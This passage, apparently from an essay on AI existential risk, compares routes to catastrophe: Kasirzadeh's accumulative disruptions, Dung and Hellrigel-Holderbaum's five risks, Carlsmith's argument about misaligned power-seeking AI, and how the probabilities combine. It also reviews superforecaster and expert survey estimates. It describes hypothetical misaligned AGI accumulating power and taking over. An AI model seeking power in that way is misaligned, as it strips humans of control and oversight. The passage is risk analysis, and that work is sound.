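She illustrates the accumulative kind with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent own more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible, while surveillance has destroyed trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, disinformation hinders the repairs, riots spread and regional conflicts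 grow into larger wars.

In this story, none of the hazards would be existential alone, so an analyst who assessed them separately might correctly give each a probability of zero, add these up and miss the danger. If accumulation is possible, an estimate needs to account for it separately. It is also a separate route to catastrophe, because it doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

Kasirzadeh classes the risk Carlsmith describes as decisive rather than accumulative, but that label only partly fits. Carlsmith's fifth premise allows many failures by many systems to add up to disempowerment, and he puts less weight than some other writers on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The main difference between their arguments is that his is about misaligned AI accumulating power, while hers is about accumulating damage to society.

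She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This explains why a collapse might spread, but to show that it would be permanent, she also needs a reason why recovery would fail everywhere, and she doesn't give one. Economies recovered from Covid-19, and connections between countries helped by letting them share vaccines and supplies.

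She thinks the complexity of the process, which critics say makes it impossible to predict, is a reason to monitor and simulate how disruptions interact. That work would be useful even if the worst outcome were very unlikely, but until researchers do it, they have little basis for estimating how likely the accumulative route is.

### Are there five independent risks?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that there are several independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of thinking. They list five risks:

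- misaligned AGI takes over
- a person or group uses aligned AGI to dominate the world
- a country starts a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first
- smaller disruptions accumulate until society collapses
- people gradually hand power to AI systems that each do what their users want.

Carlsmith discusses only the first. A war to stop a rival from building AGI is unusual because it could happen before anyone had built it, as long as governments believed that whoever had AGI could dominate everyone else. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence. If it helped a country find its rival's nuclear submarines, the rival might fear losing its ability to retaliate and become quicker to launch.

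Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the list of risks to argue against people who want their country to race for AGI and expect alignment research to make it safe. They argue that even perfect alignment would remove only the risk of takeover by misaligned AGI, and that the risks rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one risk gives little reason to reject the others.

This is a good argument against relying on alignment alone, but it does not establish five existential risks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill 100 million people or do something comparably bad, and 100 million is little more than 1 percent of the world's population. Different assumptions also don't make the risks statistically independent. They argue that a race would make catastrophe more likely in general, so a fierce race would probably raise several of the risks at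 once. They also mention that some risks might move in opposite directions. For example, if AGI turned out to be easy to align, takeover would become less likely but misuse might become more likely.

### Adding the routes together

Carlsmith's 5 percent is an estimate of one route to existential catastrophe. Suppose all the other routes together have a 3 percent chance of causing one, a figure invented for illustration. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is:

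1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.03) = 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 7.9%

This is slightly less than 8 percent because simple addition would count twice the futures in which both routes would have led to catastrophe.

Now suppose the routes share a cause. There is a 10 percent chance of a fierce race, in which misaligned power-seeking has a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe and the other routes have a 30 percent chance. Without a fierce race there is no risk at all. The overall figures are still 5 and 3 percent, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is now:

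0.1 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 6.5%

The total falls because the dangers occur in the same futures more often. It would be 5 percent if they overlapped as much as possible and 8 percent if they never overlapped. A shared cause has the opposite effect within Carlsmith's chain, where it raised the total from 5.1 to 6.0 percent in the earlier example of mild and fierce races. The effects differ because his catastrophe requires all six premises to be true, whereas any one route is enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

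A shared cause matters more for policy than for the total risk. In the example, an agreement that prevented the fierce race would remove the entire 6.5 percent risk, while preventing only misaligned power-seeking would leave 3 percent. Learning that a fierce race had begun should raise the estimate from 6.5 to 65 percent.

### What forecasters have estimated

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment published estimates of Carlsmith's premises by superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. They thought the first three premises more likely than he did and the last three much less likely. Their median estimate of the probability that all six premises are true was 1 percent. Their medians for the separate premises multiply to only 0.2 percent, but the median of a group's totals need not equal the product of its medians. Carlsmith changed his view only slightly,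 partly because he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on such long-range questions.

If the superforecasters are right, the hazards outside the premises matter relatively more. Combining a 1 percent probability for the chain of premises with the invented 3 percent for other routes gives about 4 percent, most of it from outside Carlsmith's argument. But the superforecasters gave disempowerment only a 5 percent chance after high-impact failures, so they are evidently very confident that people can contain AI. They might think 3 percent is far too high for hazards that do not resist containment.

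The superforecasters also gave a 6 percent chance that loss of control of AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200, assuming AGI exists by 2070. The difference between 1 and 6 percent does not measure the risk from other routes, because the 6 percent estimate covered a longer period, was conditional on AGI existing, and excluded deliberate misuse by people who stayed in control.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at between 10 and 25 percent, according to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). His estimate covers more than Carlsmith's because it includes both failures of AI models and misuse by people, organisations and states, but he did not give separate figures for model failures and misuse.

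A newer survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), does separate the causes. It asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. The experts gave estimates over three rounds and could revise them after seeing one another's reasons. The table gives their average probability of a catastrophe by 2030 from each of four of the risks.

| Risk | With no new measures | With practical, cost-effective measures |
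|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% |

The experts evidently saw serious dangers besides misalignment, and they did not rate misalignment as clearly the largest. But the differences between their estimates are too small to support a firm ranking. The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, for instance, runs from 15 to 27.5 percent. The risks also overlap, since competition causes harm mainly by making other failures more likely.

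Eighteen of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. If these 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against concluding that a catastrophe is likely, because they did not ask for a combined probability and the outcomes are probably correlated.

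Their figures are also a poor guide to existential risk. An event counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or did comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina would have passed the financial threshold. Earlier forecasting tournaments used a threshold of about 800 million deaths, which would still leave nine tenths of humanity alive, and their estimates ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030.
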